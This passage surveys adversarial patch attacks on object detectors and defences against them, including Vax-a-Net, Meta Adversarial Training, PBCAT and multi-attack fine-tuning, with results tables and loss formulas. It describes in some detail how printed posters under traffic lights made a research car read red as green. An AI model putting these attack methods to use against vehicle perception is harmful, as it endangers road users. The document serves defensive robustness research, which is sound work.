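The team tested the detectors with patches from two search methods that did not use the generator. One, from Braunegg and colleagues, adjusts the pixels directly. The other produces the patch through a deep image prior, a network whose structure tends to produce natural-looking textures. Both methods made patches of 300 by 300 pixels that imitated ten classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase.

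In the grey-box test, the attacker had the public weights of the original detector but not those of the hardened one. In the white-box test, the attacker made the patches using the hardened detector itself. Patches of random noise served as a control, since they cover part of the image but aren't designed to fool a detector. The table gives mAP over the ten classes for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and for Mask R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101, which had the best results under pixel patches.

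| Test images | Faster R-CNN, original | Faster R-CNN, hardened | Mask R-CNN, original | Mask R-CNN, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 41.79 | 41.38 | 45.70 | 45.54 |
| Random noise | 35.11 | 36.39 | 38.76 | 40.38 |
| Pixel patch made on the original detector | 3.86 | 33.06 | 4.36 | 40.55 |
| Deep-image-prior patch made on the original detector | 4.75 | 9.71 | 7.72 | 20.39 |
| Pixel patch made on the hardened detector | – | 5.63 | – | 14.89 |
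| Deep-image-prior patch made on the hardened detector | – | 5.11 | – | 17.55 |

On clean images, all the hardened detectors stayed within one point of their original mAP, and RetinaNet gained slightly. Against old pixel patches, Faster R-CNN recovered to within about three points of its score with random noise, and Mask R-CNN matched its score with noise. The pixel search had played no part in the training, so the protection carried over to patches from another method.

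It carried over much less to patches with different textures, and hardly at all to new ones. If the score with random noise is the upper limit for a defence, Faster R-CNN recovered about 90% of its lost accuracy against old pixel patches and 5% against new ones. RetinaNet did even worse against new pixel patches, with its score rising only from 3.52 to 4.43. Mask R-CNN with ResNeXt-101 recovered 29%. For both Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, the larger backbone gave higher scores than ResNet-50 against new patches.

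The detector may still have been finding real objects when its score fell to 3.86. Suppose 100 of 5,000 test images contain one clock each, and a patch in every image makes the detector report a false clock with more confidence than any real one. Even if it finds all the real clocks, only 100 of its 5,100 clock boxes are right, and its average precision for clocks cannot exceed 2%. Gittings and colleagues do not specify which patches they used when scoring each class, but false boxes of this kind could account for most of the fall. The score doesn't distinguish false obstacles from missed pedestrians, which pose different dangers for a self-driving car.

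### Why old patches flatter a defence

A patch search fits its patch to one particular set of weights. Any further training changes those weights, which may be enough to make an old patch fail. As in the two-feature game, hardening stopped the old pixel patches, but a new search found others that worked nearly as well as the old ones had.

Vax-a-Net's training record also suggests that hardening the network changed which patches could fool it. As training went on, the generator's latest patches became less effective against the original classifier, although their success rate fluctuated.

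The team did not test the old patches on a detector trained for equally long on clean photographs alone, which would have been a useful control. If the patches had also failed against that detector, the generator would have contributed little to the 33.06. The random-noise control shows how much accuracy a detector loses when something covers part of the image, but not whether ordinary retraining would have made the old patches ineffective.

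Testing with old patches corresponds to a real situation, in which a carmaker starts from a public detector, hardens it and keeps the new weights secret. But deep-image-prior patches made on the public weights still left Faster R-CNN at 9.71 mAP, so an attacker could do nearly as much damage without access to the hardened detector. Gittings and colleagues charted only the results for old patches on their workshop poster and referred readers to the paper for the white-box results.

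The team thinks the result against deep-image-prior patches was weak because the generator's own patches were probably not similar enough to them. They suggest that the white-box result arose because the generator did not produce varied enough attacks, perhaps because of too little training, the wrong optimiser or a poor schedule. They did not test these possibilities separately.

The generator's low resolution may be another reason. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, a patch that covers a quarter of the area is about 277 pixels wide. A 64 by 64 generated patch has to be stretched to more than four times its width, so it cannot contain fine detail. The test patches had about 22 times as many pixels and could contain patterns that never appeared in the detector's training.

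The number of classes is a less likely cause, because Vax-a-Net's protection stayed about the same when the team trained it against anywhere from 1 to 50 classes. Classifiers kept much more of their protection against new patches than detectors did, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

### From everyday photographs to the road

COCO is not a driving dataset, and of the ten classes in the test only "person" is a major concern in traffic. None of the test patches imitated a car or a traffic light. The patches were meant to make a detector report objects that were not there, so the experiment did not test whether the hardened detectors could find a pedestrian wearing clothing designed to hide them from a detector.

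The Surrey team inserted all the patches digitally. Braunegg and colleagues compared digital versions of their patches with printed ones, which appeared in 1,011 photographs that 20 volunteers took in public places. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended false object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs. For RetinaNet, the rate fell from 39% to 3%. A printed patch typically filled about 2% of a photograph, a smaller share than any patch in the Surrey tests. The original detectors' near-total failure therefore probably overstates the danger from a printed patch. The Surrey team photographed a printed patch for Vax-a-Net's classifiers but did not report such a test for the hardened detectors.

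The Surrey team later moved to driving scenes. In *SEGGUARD*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2024) used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to harden networks that give every pixel a class such as "road" or "vegetation". They used patches meant to spread a chosen class across the rest of the scene. They also tried to make a chosen class disappear, but they report in the supplement that the generator's patches did not depend on which class they had chosen. They did not train a defence against that attack.

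### Larger generators and other answers

SegGuard offers the best evidence that the 2021 generator was too limited. It compares a generator that makes 64 by 64 patches, the same size as before, with a larger one that makes 256 by 512 patches. The table gives the results for a network called DDRNet under pixel-searched patches. The score is the IoU between the predicted and true areas of the class that each patch imitates, averaged over 19 classes. Without an attack, DDRNet's average IoU was 0.78.

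| Generator used in training | Patches made on the original network | Patches made on the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | – |
| 64 by 64 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 256 by 512 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the small generator, the gap between old and new patches was again large, as in 2021. The large generator almost closed it. The class input also mattered, since training with a large generator that lacked one gave a score of only 0.44 against new patches. On two other networks, BiSeNet and ICNet, even the small generator gave fairly good protection, and the large one again did better.

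This may not apply to detectors, for two reasons. The test patches were 300 by 600 pixels, close to the size of the large generator's output, so they were more familiar than the 2021 test patches. The score also leaves out the pixels under the patch, where the 2021 detectors reported false objects. The team has not published a test of the larger generator on an object detector.

Other researchers have found the same gap without using a generator. Lee and Na trained YOLOv5 on a fixed set of 50 patches from their faster search. The attack success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2% for those patches, but was still 58.8% when they repeated the attack on the hardened detector. The 16.2% may be too favourable. The hardened detector's mAP was 0.755 with the familiar patches and 0.468 on clean images, which suggests that the patched images came from its training set. Bayer and colleagues hardened YOLOv10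 over several rounds. When they replaced the patch with a new one each round, average precision under attack, averaged over all rounds, was still about 0.10 below the 0.52 measured with plain grey patches, which were their control.

The trouble with deep-image-prior patches fits the findings of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compared 11 defences. It found that natural-looking patches are hard to stop mainly because they come from a different distribution than the patches a defence was built for, not because of their fine, high-frequency detail, which is the usual explanation. A dataset with 94 types of patches improved existing defences by 15.09% in average precision, so a generator might also do better if its patches had more varied textures.

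Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, got much better white-box results with Faster R-CNN and ResNet-50, the combination that had reached only 5.63 in the Surrey tests. They compute the training attacks from the detector's gradient instead of using a generator. Their test patches hide people, and they report average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, so the scores are not comparable with the Surrey figures. The undefended detector scored 37.3 under attack. Training on patches alone did not help, with a score of 35.4. Adding faint noise over the whole image, limited to 4 brightness levels, raised the score to 72.8.

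They gained another five points by dividing each training patch into 64 squares and keeping the half where the gradient was largest. The final detector scored 77.6 under attack. On clean images it scored 95.4, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector. Larger training patches could not replace the noise. In a separate test, doubling the width of the training patches lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4, possibly because a large patch hides too much of the person beneath it.

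## Traffic lights and patches that must be updated during training

The best universal patch changes with the detector's weights, so patches become outdated during training, as the old pixel patches did in the Surrey experiment. A detector that keeps training on old patches learns little about the new patches an attacker would make.

The obvious remedy is to search for a new patch at every training step, but this would take far too long. The best universal patch ξ solves

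$$\max_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\big[L(\theta,\, F(x,\xi,r),\, y)\big]$$

where F pastes the patch into the image x at a random position r. Averaging over many images makes the search slow. Lee and Na needed 49.4 hours to make one patch for YOLOv5 in the conventional way, and about 4.5 hours per patch with their faster search. The traffic light detector described below trained for about 76,000 steps. At 4.5 hours per step, the searches alone would take 39 years.

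A generator avoids these searches by learning to produce patches in a single pass. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) describes a method developed at Bosch, a car parts supplier, that instead stores a set of patches and keeps adapting them while the detector trains.

### Meta Adversarial Training

Meta Adversarial Training (MAT) relies on the fact that a single training step barely changes the detector. A patch that worked well a moment ago is therefore a good starting point for the next search, which then needs only a few steps. The method works as follows:

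1. Before training, create P patches. Give each one a false class to imitate and a fixed step size between 0.0001 and 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each patch starts as random noise or as a piece of a training image.
2. For each training image x, draw a stored patch Ξ and a position r at random. A more expensive version draws several and keeps the one that raises the detector's loss most.
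3. Copy the patch and refine the copy ξ in K steps, so that the detector moves towards the false label ŷ.
4. Paste the refined copy into the image and update the detector with the true labels.
5. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the refined copy, and go on to the next image.

Steps 3 and 5 are

$$\xi \leftarrow \Pi\big(\xi - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\xi L(\theta,\, F(x,\xi,r),\, \hat y))\big)$$

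$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi$$

where α is the patch's step size and Π keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel in a stored patch has the value 0.40, the step size is 0.1, and three refinement steps all brighten it. The detector trains on a patch in which this pixel is 0.70. With σ = 0.25, the stored value then becomes 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.475.

The stored patch moves only part of the way toward the refined copy because all K steps use the same image and position, which makes the copy fit that one image too closely. Small moves over many images preserve whatever works on most of them. The update comes from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that learns good starting points for later searches. The patches are used only during training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

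An earlier method, universal adversarial training (UAT), stores only one patch, refines it once per training step and keeps the whole change, which is equivalent to MAT with P = 1, K = 1 and σ = 1. Metzen and colleagues argue that a detector can easily overfit to a single patch, even one that keeps changing.

### The traffic light experiment

Metzen and colleagues trained YOLOv3 from scratch on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, which has four classes. They resized the images to 1280 by 704 pixels and pasted in patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each covering 0.45% of the image. During training, the patches never overlapped a traffic light. MAT used ten patches, drawn at random, and three refinement steps.

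The tests used new patches made against each finished detector, with full access to its weights and 4,000 search steps per patch. The attacks varied in step size, starting pattern and the loss they tried to raise. Some also used a filter that allowed only smooth patterns. The table gives the mAP without an attack, under two kinds of attack and under the strongest attack of any kind.

| Training | No attack | Search from random noise | Smooth patches | Strongest attack |
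|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MAT, 1 patch, 1 refinement step | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MAT, 10 patches, 1 refinement step | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MAT, 10 patches, 3 refinement steps | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The same, with patches that start as pieces of images | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The best version of MAT recovered about 90% of the mAP lost to the strongest attack, without lowering mAP on clean images. UAT recovered about half. If the tests had included only searches from random noise, UAT would have looked almost perfect, and storing more than one patch would have seemed unnecessary.

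The patches mainly made the detector report traffic lights that did not exist. Mean recall, the share of real lights found, fell only from 0.47 to 0.37 under the strongest attack on the ordinary detector. With MAT it fell from 0.45 to between 0.42 and 0.43. The false lights appeared on or near the patch, and the patches that caused them often looked like traffic lights. This may be why starting the stored patches from pieces of real images helped, since the detector then trained on more realistic patterns.

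The test was easier for the defence than the Surrey tests, in which patches covered 5% to 25% of the image. The patches were also digital only, and were the same size in training and testing. A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, although a looser rule makes some sense for objects only a few pixels wide.

MAT also protected a classifier against larger patches. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the patches covered about 14% of each image. The strongest attack cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 55% to 2%. With MAT and 1,000 stored patches, accuracy was 59% on clean images and 53% under attack, compared with 9% under attack for UAT. The MAT classifier's accuracy was 57% under an attack that does not use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

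Each training step needs K forward and backward passes through the network to refine the patch, and one more to update the network. With three refinement steps, training therefore takes about four times as much computation as usual. Metzen and colleagues report training times only for the classifier, which used five refinement steps. Training it took about two days on one GPU, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

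### A stored set compared with a generator

A generator can in principle produce unlimited different patches, but it may produce only a few, as AdvRoad's did when it trained without a discriminator. MAT is limited to the patches it stores, and uses different false classes, step sizes and starting images to keep them varied. The starting images seem to matter most. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 53% to 50% without the false classes, and to 23% when the patches started as random noise.

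Stored patches can also become outdated as the model trains. MAT updates a patch only when it selects it, so each patch in a set of 1,000 is updated about once every 1,000 images. In the classifier experiment, which used 128 images per training step, that was about every eight steps. A detector that trains on one image at a time would change much more between updates, so the refinement steps would have to correct for a larger change. By contrast, an update to a generator changes all of its patches at once.

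Training against a generator usually takes less compute per step than MAT. A generator updated once per detector step adds one forward and backward pass through the detector, whereas MAT adds three or five. This advantage disappears if the generator needs several updates per detector step to keep pace with the detector, as Wang and Yu's did. MAT also avoids the long pre-training that the Surrey generator needed.

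Whether stored patches or a generator needs less memory depends on the size and number of the patches. A generator's size does not depend on how many patches it produces. Ten colour patches of 64 by 64 pixels contain about 123,000 numbers, or half a megabyte. A set of 1,000 patches of 256 by 512 pixels, the size that the larger SegGuard generator produces, would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Metzen and colleagues chose the number of patches roughly in proportion to the number of classes, with 2.5 to 5 per class. At that ratio, COCO's 80 classes would need 200 to 400 patches.

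These comparisons are based on how the methods work, since Metzen and colleagues did not test a generator. They mention an earlier generator for universal perturbations and group it with defences in which the model may overfit because the attacks change too slowly.

### A poster under the traffic light

Traffic lights are difficult targets for a patch. They are small in the image, averaging 11 by 23 pixels in the Bosch dataset. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign but can hardly reach the lamps of a traffic light. The light also changes colour while the patch stays the same, so one patch has to work in every state.

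Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, placed the patch directly under the light, where people often attach posters to the pole. They focused on making detectors mistake red for green. They considered hiding a light less realistic because a car can look up the light's position on a map, and they considered invented lights implausible for similar reasons. This matters for the Bosch results because MAT's largest gain was against invented lights. Metzen and colleagues did not separately measure how often a patch made the detector mistake red for green.

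To make a patch, Pavlitska and colleagues minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{cls} + \beta L_{bbox} + \gamma L_{TV} + \delta L_{green}$$

The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the red light is green, and the second keeps the predicted box on the real light. The third is total variation, the smoothness penalty described earlier. The fourth penalises green areas in the patch, because the detector might report a green blob on the poster as another traffic light. The attacker knows the detector's weights. For each traffic light in a training image, the method scales the patch to two or three times the width of the light and takes ten PGD steps.

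The digital tests targeted YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 on four datasets with 4 to 20 classes. The patches changed red to green reliably in the examples shown, but the study gives no success rates. The Bosch dataset was the easiest to attack, possibly because it has the fewest classes. On two other datasets, the patches sometimes hid lights or created false ones. Larger lights were easier to attack than smaller ones in the same image, and YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. A patch meant to turn red arrows green also made the detector confuse green arrows that pointed in different directions.

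They then printed patches and placed them under a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. Patches 60 and 75 centimetres wide worked about equally well at all distances, but a 45-centimetre patch did not stop the detector from reporting red from further away. Unexpectedly, a patch trained with the box term turned red into green in digital images but, once printed, only suppressed the detection of red. The car would then detect no light at all, an error that a map could reveal.

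The last test used a self-driving research car, based on an Audi Q5, in a closed test area. Its software, ATLAS, combines YOLO detections from several cameras with earlier frames and a map. The largest patch, 80 centimetres wide, worked best. Under an overcast sky it sometimes changed the car's decision from red to green, but in bright sunshine it only slightly lowered the confidence. Where two traffic lights applied to the car, attacking one had no effect, because ATLAS relied on the other.

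When the attack succeeded at medium distances, the car drove towards the red light without slowing down. At less than 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recognised the red light again, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres, ATLAS always recognised the red light, but the car could no longer stop before the line and came to a halt in the intersection.

None of these tests used a hardened detector. Training on other objects may give only partial protection. In *AdROD* (2026), two patches that hide traffic lights from the detector had success rates of 44% and 73%, which fell to 23% and 48% after hardening on stop signs. A closer test of MAT would place its patches under the lights during training and optimize them to make the detector classify red lights as green. The patches would also have to vary in size. Metzen and colleagues' 64-pixel patches are nearly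 six times as wide as the average light in the Bosch dataset, about twice the relative width of Pavlitska and colleagues' posters.

### PBCAT: patches combined with faint noise

PBCAT, the method behind the strong Faster R-CNN results in the previous section, also manages without a stored set of patches. Li and colleagues update the training attack and the detector from the same gradient calculation. The attacked image is

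$$x' = x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad |\delta_p| \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad |\delta_g| \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here δ_p is a strong change inside the patches, δ_g is faint noise over the whole image, and the mask M marks the parts of the patches in use. Half of the objects in the training images get a patch whose width is 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, so a pedestrian of 60 by 180 pixels gets a patch about 53 pixels wide. The patch's position varies randomly around the centre of the box so that the detector can't learn to use it to find the box's edges.

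One forward and backward pass gives the gradients for both the pixels and the detector's weights. PBCAT uses them to update the detector, the patch and the noise, and to choose which squares of the patch to keep. The patch and noise carry over to the next pass, so they keep adapting as the detector changes. Choosing the squares at random instead of by gradient lowered the detector's score against AdvPatch, a patch that hides people, from 77.6 to 59.0.

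The noise is meant to prepare the detector for attacks that cover a large area, such as printed clothes. Unlike a larger patch, it covers the whole person without hiding anything. Li and colleagues tested this with two kinds of clothing pattern that they had not used in training: AdvTexture, which comes from Hu and colleagues' generator, and AdvCaT, which looks like camouflage. The table gives average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, under white-box attacks. The detectors include FCOS, a one-stage model, and DN-DETR, a transformer.

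| Detector and attack | No hardening | Trained on noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, AdvPatch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, AdvTexture | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| FCOS, AdvCaT | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, AdvPatch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR, AdvTexture | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
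| DN-DETR, AdvCaT | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

PBCAT had the highest score in every row, but its gains varied widely. On FCOS, it improved the score against AdvPatch by only four points. Training on patches alone gave a Faster R-CNN almost no protection against clothing, with scores of 1.6 and 0.8, so combining patches with noise is essential. Li and colleagues also attacked all 80 COCO classes with small patches fitted to each image. Average precision rose from 18.4 without hardening to 37.8 with PBCAT, which still leaves many objects undetected.

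For Faster R-CNN, training took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for noise alone. Li and colleagues count one pass per training step for PBCAT and n × (p + 1) for MAT, where n is the number of objects in the image and p is the number of candidate patches. The MAT formula overstates the count for the traffic light experiment, which used one patch per image and needed four passes regardless of the number of lights.

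PBCAT is not yet an option for most traffic light detectors. It starts from a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier, and Li and colleagues found none available for the YOLO family, which Pavlitska and colleagues describe as the most common choice for traffic lights. The evidence from real scenes is also limited. In four videos of people in adversarial clothes, the hardened Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in most frames, but the study gives no figures.

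Later results differ widely, mainly because of what the attacker knew. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines adversarial training with a method that separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. It reports an average precision of 93.2 against AdvPatch and 100 against AdvTexture, but the attack patterns were made using the undefended detector. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, digital clothing textures made specifically to attack an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN reduced the detector's average precision to 6.0.

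## Which attacks to train on, and what hardening costs

PBCAT protected detectors much better when it trained them on patches and faint noise together than on patches alone. A generator could learn to produce either, so its builder has to choose which attacks to train the detector on. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on several kinds of attack and tested each hardened detector against all of them. Training on strong attacks with different aims gave the best protection. However, the test attacks targeted the original detectors, not the hardened ones, so the scores are probably too high.

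### Four attacks and three scores

The comparison covers four digital attacks that can change the whole image. None of them uses a patch.

- OSFD distorts the features that the backbone extracts from objects, without aiming for a particular mistake.
- EBAD gives objects a false class. It builds the attack on several models and refines it by querying a victim model.
- CAA also gives objects a false class, and exploits the fact that some objects usually appear together.
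- PhantomSponges, the slowing attack mentioned earlier, adds the same perturbation to every image to create false boxes.

EBAD and CAA come in several strengths. EBAD-50 can change each pixel by up to 50 of the 255 brightness levels, which visibly distorts the picture, while OSFD stays within 7. The 30 in CAA-30 limits the change at each step of the attack, not the total change. Pixel limits are a poor guide to what people notice. OSFD images differed from the originals by about 0.2 on LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images. EBAD-10 images differed by only 0.11, despite their higher pixel limit.

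Winter and colleagues added two scores because a drop in mAP doesn't show whether the boxes or the classes went wrong. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it ignores labels. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that get a well-placed box with the right class. If a detector finds nine of ten cars but labels four of those nine as buses, its CSR is 50%, while AP_loc counts all nine boxes as correct.

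EBAD-50 lowered the original YOLOv3's AP_loc from 79.6 to 64.0 and roughly halved its CSR, from 85.8 to 41.7. OSFD lowered AP_loc to 5.2 and CSR to 25.6. The two scores do not completely separate the types of error, since an object without a box lowers both. False boxes on the background lower only AP_loc, which may be why OSFD reduced AP_loc more than CSR.

### Training on one attack or two

Both detectors had already been trained on COCO. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned them on attacked photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, with 50 passes over the data for YOLOv3 and 20 for Faster R-CNN. In the mixed training sets, each photograph appeared with only one attack. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

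| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | OSFD | EBAD-50 | CAA-30 | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 73.0 |
| CAA-30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
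| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD-50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Training on PhantomSponges made the detector more robust to the other three attacks, but much less so than training on any of those attacks did. Every training image contained the same perturbation, so the detector had little variety to learn from. A generator that settles on one successful pattern would probably have the same drawback.

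Weak attacks also made poor training material. After training on EBAD-10, YOLOv3 still scored 75.4 mAP on clean images but only 38.1 under CAA-30. Training on EBAD-50 raised the CAA-30 score to 66.8 but lowered the clean-image score by almost seven points.

OSFD was the best single attack to train on, but it left the detector vulnerable to strong mislabelling. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD-50 raised the score under EBAD-50 by 11.3 points and lowered it by only 0.5 on clean images and 0.2 under OSFD. Under EBAD-50, an equal mix of the two improved CSR more than AP_loc. Compared with OSFD alone, CSR rose from 62.7 to 73.7 and AP_loc from 66.6 to 72.5.

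A detector should resist EBAD-50 better after training on it, so CAA-30, which was in neither the OSFD nor the EBAD-50 training set, is a better test. The detector trained on the 75:25 mix scored 69.6 against CAA-30, higher than after training on either attack alone, which supports combining attacks with different aims. Faster R-CNN scored about the same under CAA-30 after training on the mix (68.8) as after training on EBAD-50 alone (68.6). The mix still gave it much broader protection, with scores of 65.8 under OSFD and 62.1 under EBAD-50, while training on EBAD-50 alone gave it only 33.7 under OSFD.

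### Attacks made for the original detector

Winter and colleagues tested the hardened detectors with the same attacks they used on the original detectors, and do not mention generating new ones. The 69.1 therefore measures how well the hardened YOLOv3 performs on images made to fool the original. Someone with the hardened model's weights could make new attacks against it, and in the Surrey experiment new patches removed most of the apparent protection.

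In the control, fine-tuning on clean photographs alone raised YOLOv3's mAP under EBAD-10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training on photographs that resemble the test images. Changing the weights may also have made the old attacks less effective. They found, for example, that the older attack TOG cut one YOLOv3 implementation's mAP from 78.72 to 1.88, but another's only from 75.84 to 59.47.

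OSFD is designed to transfer between models, so it is less sensitive to changes in the weights. Clean fine-tuning raised the score under OSFD only from 6.6 to 8.3, so nearly all of the rise to 69.1 came from training on attacks. But this experiment doesn't show how the hardened detector would do against a new OSFD attack.

One test does match a realistic black-box attack, because the attacker never had YOLOv3's weights, before or after hardening. OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN cut the original YOLOv3 to 22.4 mAP, but the OSFD-trained version scored 69.8 on them. A more determined attacker could harden a substitute model in the same way and make the images on that.

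### Seconds per image

On one graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. Attacking the 5,011 VOC 2007 training photographs once would therefore take about 24 hours with EBAD, 61 with OSFD and 117 with CAA. PhantomSponges reuses one perturbation, so it needs no search for each image.

Training on a fixed set of attacked images is practical, but updating the set as the detector changes is too slow with OSFD. Remaking the OSFD images before each of YOLOv3's 50 training passes would take about 128 days. A generator as fast as UEA, which needs 0.01 seconds per image, could attack the whole set in under a minute. Its attacks would also have to be as strong and varied as the mix of OSFD and EBAD attacks, and Winter and colleagues did not include a generator in their comparison.

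### Diluting attacks with clean images

Replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones saves computation and might preserve clean accuracy. The table shows each detector's mAP under OSFD attacks made on its original version, after training with different shares of OSFD images.

| Share of training images attacked | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
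| 0% | 75.8 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 64.1 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 66.0 | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |

Winter and colleagues recommend attacking every training image, because mixing in clean images loses more robustness than it gains in clean accuracy. This tradeoff is clearest for training on CAA-30. With only a quarter of the images attacked, YOLOv3 gained 2.0 points on clean images but fell from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD. In the YOLOv3 results above, training with half clean images gave lower clean accuracy than training with none, which is odd and may be chance.

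For Faster R-CNN, the case for dilution is stronger. Cutting the share of OSFD images from 100% to 25% gained 3.3 points on clean images and lost 9.4 under attack. The diluted version has a better weighted average as long as fewer than about 26% of images are attacked, and a car will encounter far fewer than that. The same calculation would favour no hardening at all if fewer than about 5% of images were attacked. But an average is a poor guide to safety, because an attacker can choose the place and moment where a mistake does most harm.

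### Weak transfer to DINO

DINO, a transformer detector, resisted most attacks made on other models. Winter and colleagues used a version with a large Swin transformer backbone, which scored 89.6 mAP on clean images. EBAD, CAA and PhantomSponges each lowered that score by less than 5%. OSFD lowered it to about 65 with images made on YOLOv3, and to about 54 with images made on a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone.

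The transformer design does not explain this resistance, because the original DETR, a transformer with a convolutional ResNet-50 backbone, lost about 90% or more of its mAP to the same OSFD attacks. Similarity between the backbones of the attacked detector and the model used to make the attack may matter more, since the attack made with another Swin model did the most damage to DINO. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among hardened detectors, where attacks transferred more easily between detector designs with the same backbone than between different backbones. But a Swin backbone alone does not make a detector resistant, since the Mask R-CNN with the Swin backbone lost more than three quarters of its mAP to OSFD images made with convolutional models.

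None of these attacks used DINO's own weights. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attacked it directly. In a transformer detector, the encoder refines the features of each part of the image by combining them with features from other parts. Attention weights set how much each part contributes. The attack disrupts these weights wherever the detector has found an object:

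$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n_h |O|}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t \in O} \mathrm{MSE}\big(Z_t^{(m)}(x+\delta),\; Z_t^{*(m)}\big)$$

O is the set of positions inside the detected boxes, and n_h is the number of attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. Z contains the raw scores that determine the weights, Z* is a corrupted version of the scores for the clean image, and MSE is the mean squared difference. One corrupted version makes all the scores equal, so that every input available to an object's position gets the same weight. Others reverse the order of the scores, shuffle them, or move the highest score to the least relevant position. PGD searches for a perturbation that brings Z close to the chosen Z*.

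With a limit of 8 brightness levels and ten steps, this attack cut DINO's mAP on COCO from 56.8 to 1.44. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison cut it to 7.3. DINO therefore needs at least as much protection as older detectors if an attacker can obtain its weights. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) likewise concludes that DETR's attention gives insufficient protection. In tests by Li and colleagues, an attack limited to only 4 levels cut the average precision of an undefended DN-DETR, a related model, from 61.9 to 0.2.

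Direct attacks can still weaken when the attacked images are resized. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, on DETR. The detector scored 13.23 mAP at the image size the attack used, but 66.56 after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. An attacker might overcome this by averaging over different sizes during the search, as makers of printed patches do.

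### Why clean accuracy falls

A detector can use faint details to recognise objects in clean images, but an attacker can easily change those details. Adversarial training makes the detector rely on them less, so it has less information to use when nobody is attacking. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* tested whether training on clean images conflicts with training on attacked ones, using an SSD hardened with Zhang and Wang's method. After a few training steps on attacked images, the loss on clean images rose in most cases. Training on clean images also raised the loss on attacked ones, though by less.

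The study measured the conflict through the gradients g₁ and g₂ that clean and attacked images produce for the same weights:

$$R = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}$$

Suppose a layer has two weights, with gradients of (1, 2) for clean images and (1, −1) for attacked ones. Then R = (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and a small gradient step that lowers the loss on attacked images therefore raises it on clean ones. If the gradients are at right angles, R is 0 and a small step on one kind of image hardly affects the loss on the other. In the hardened SSD, the gradients overlapped strongly, and R was sometimes negative in the first few layers.

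### RobustDet: different weights for attacked images

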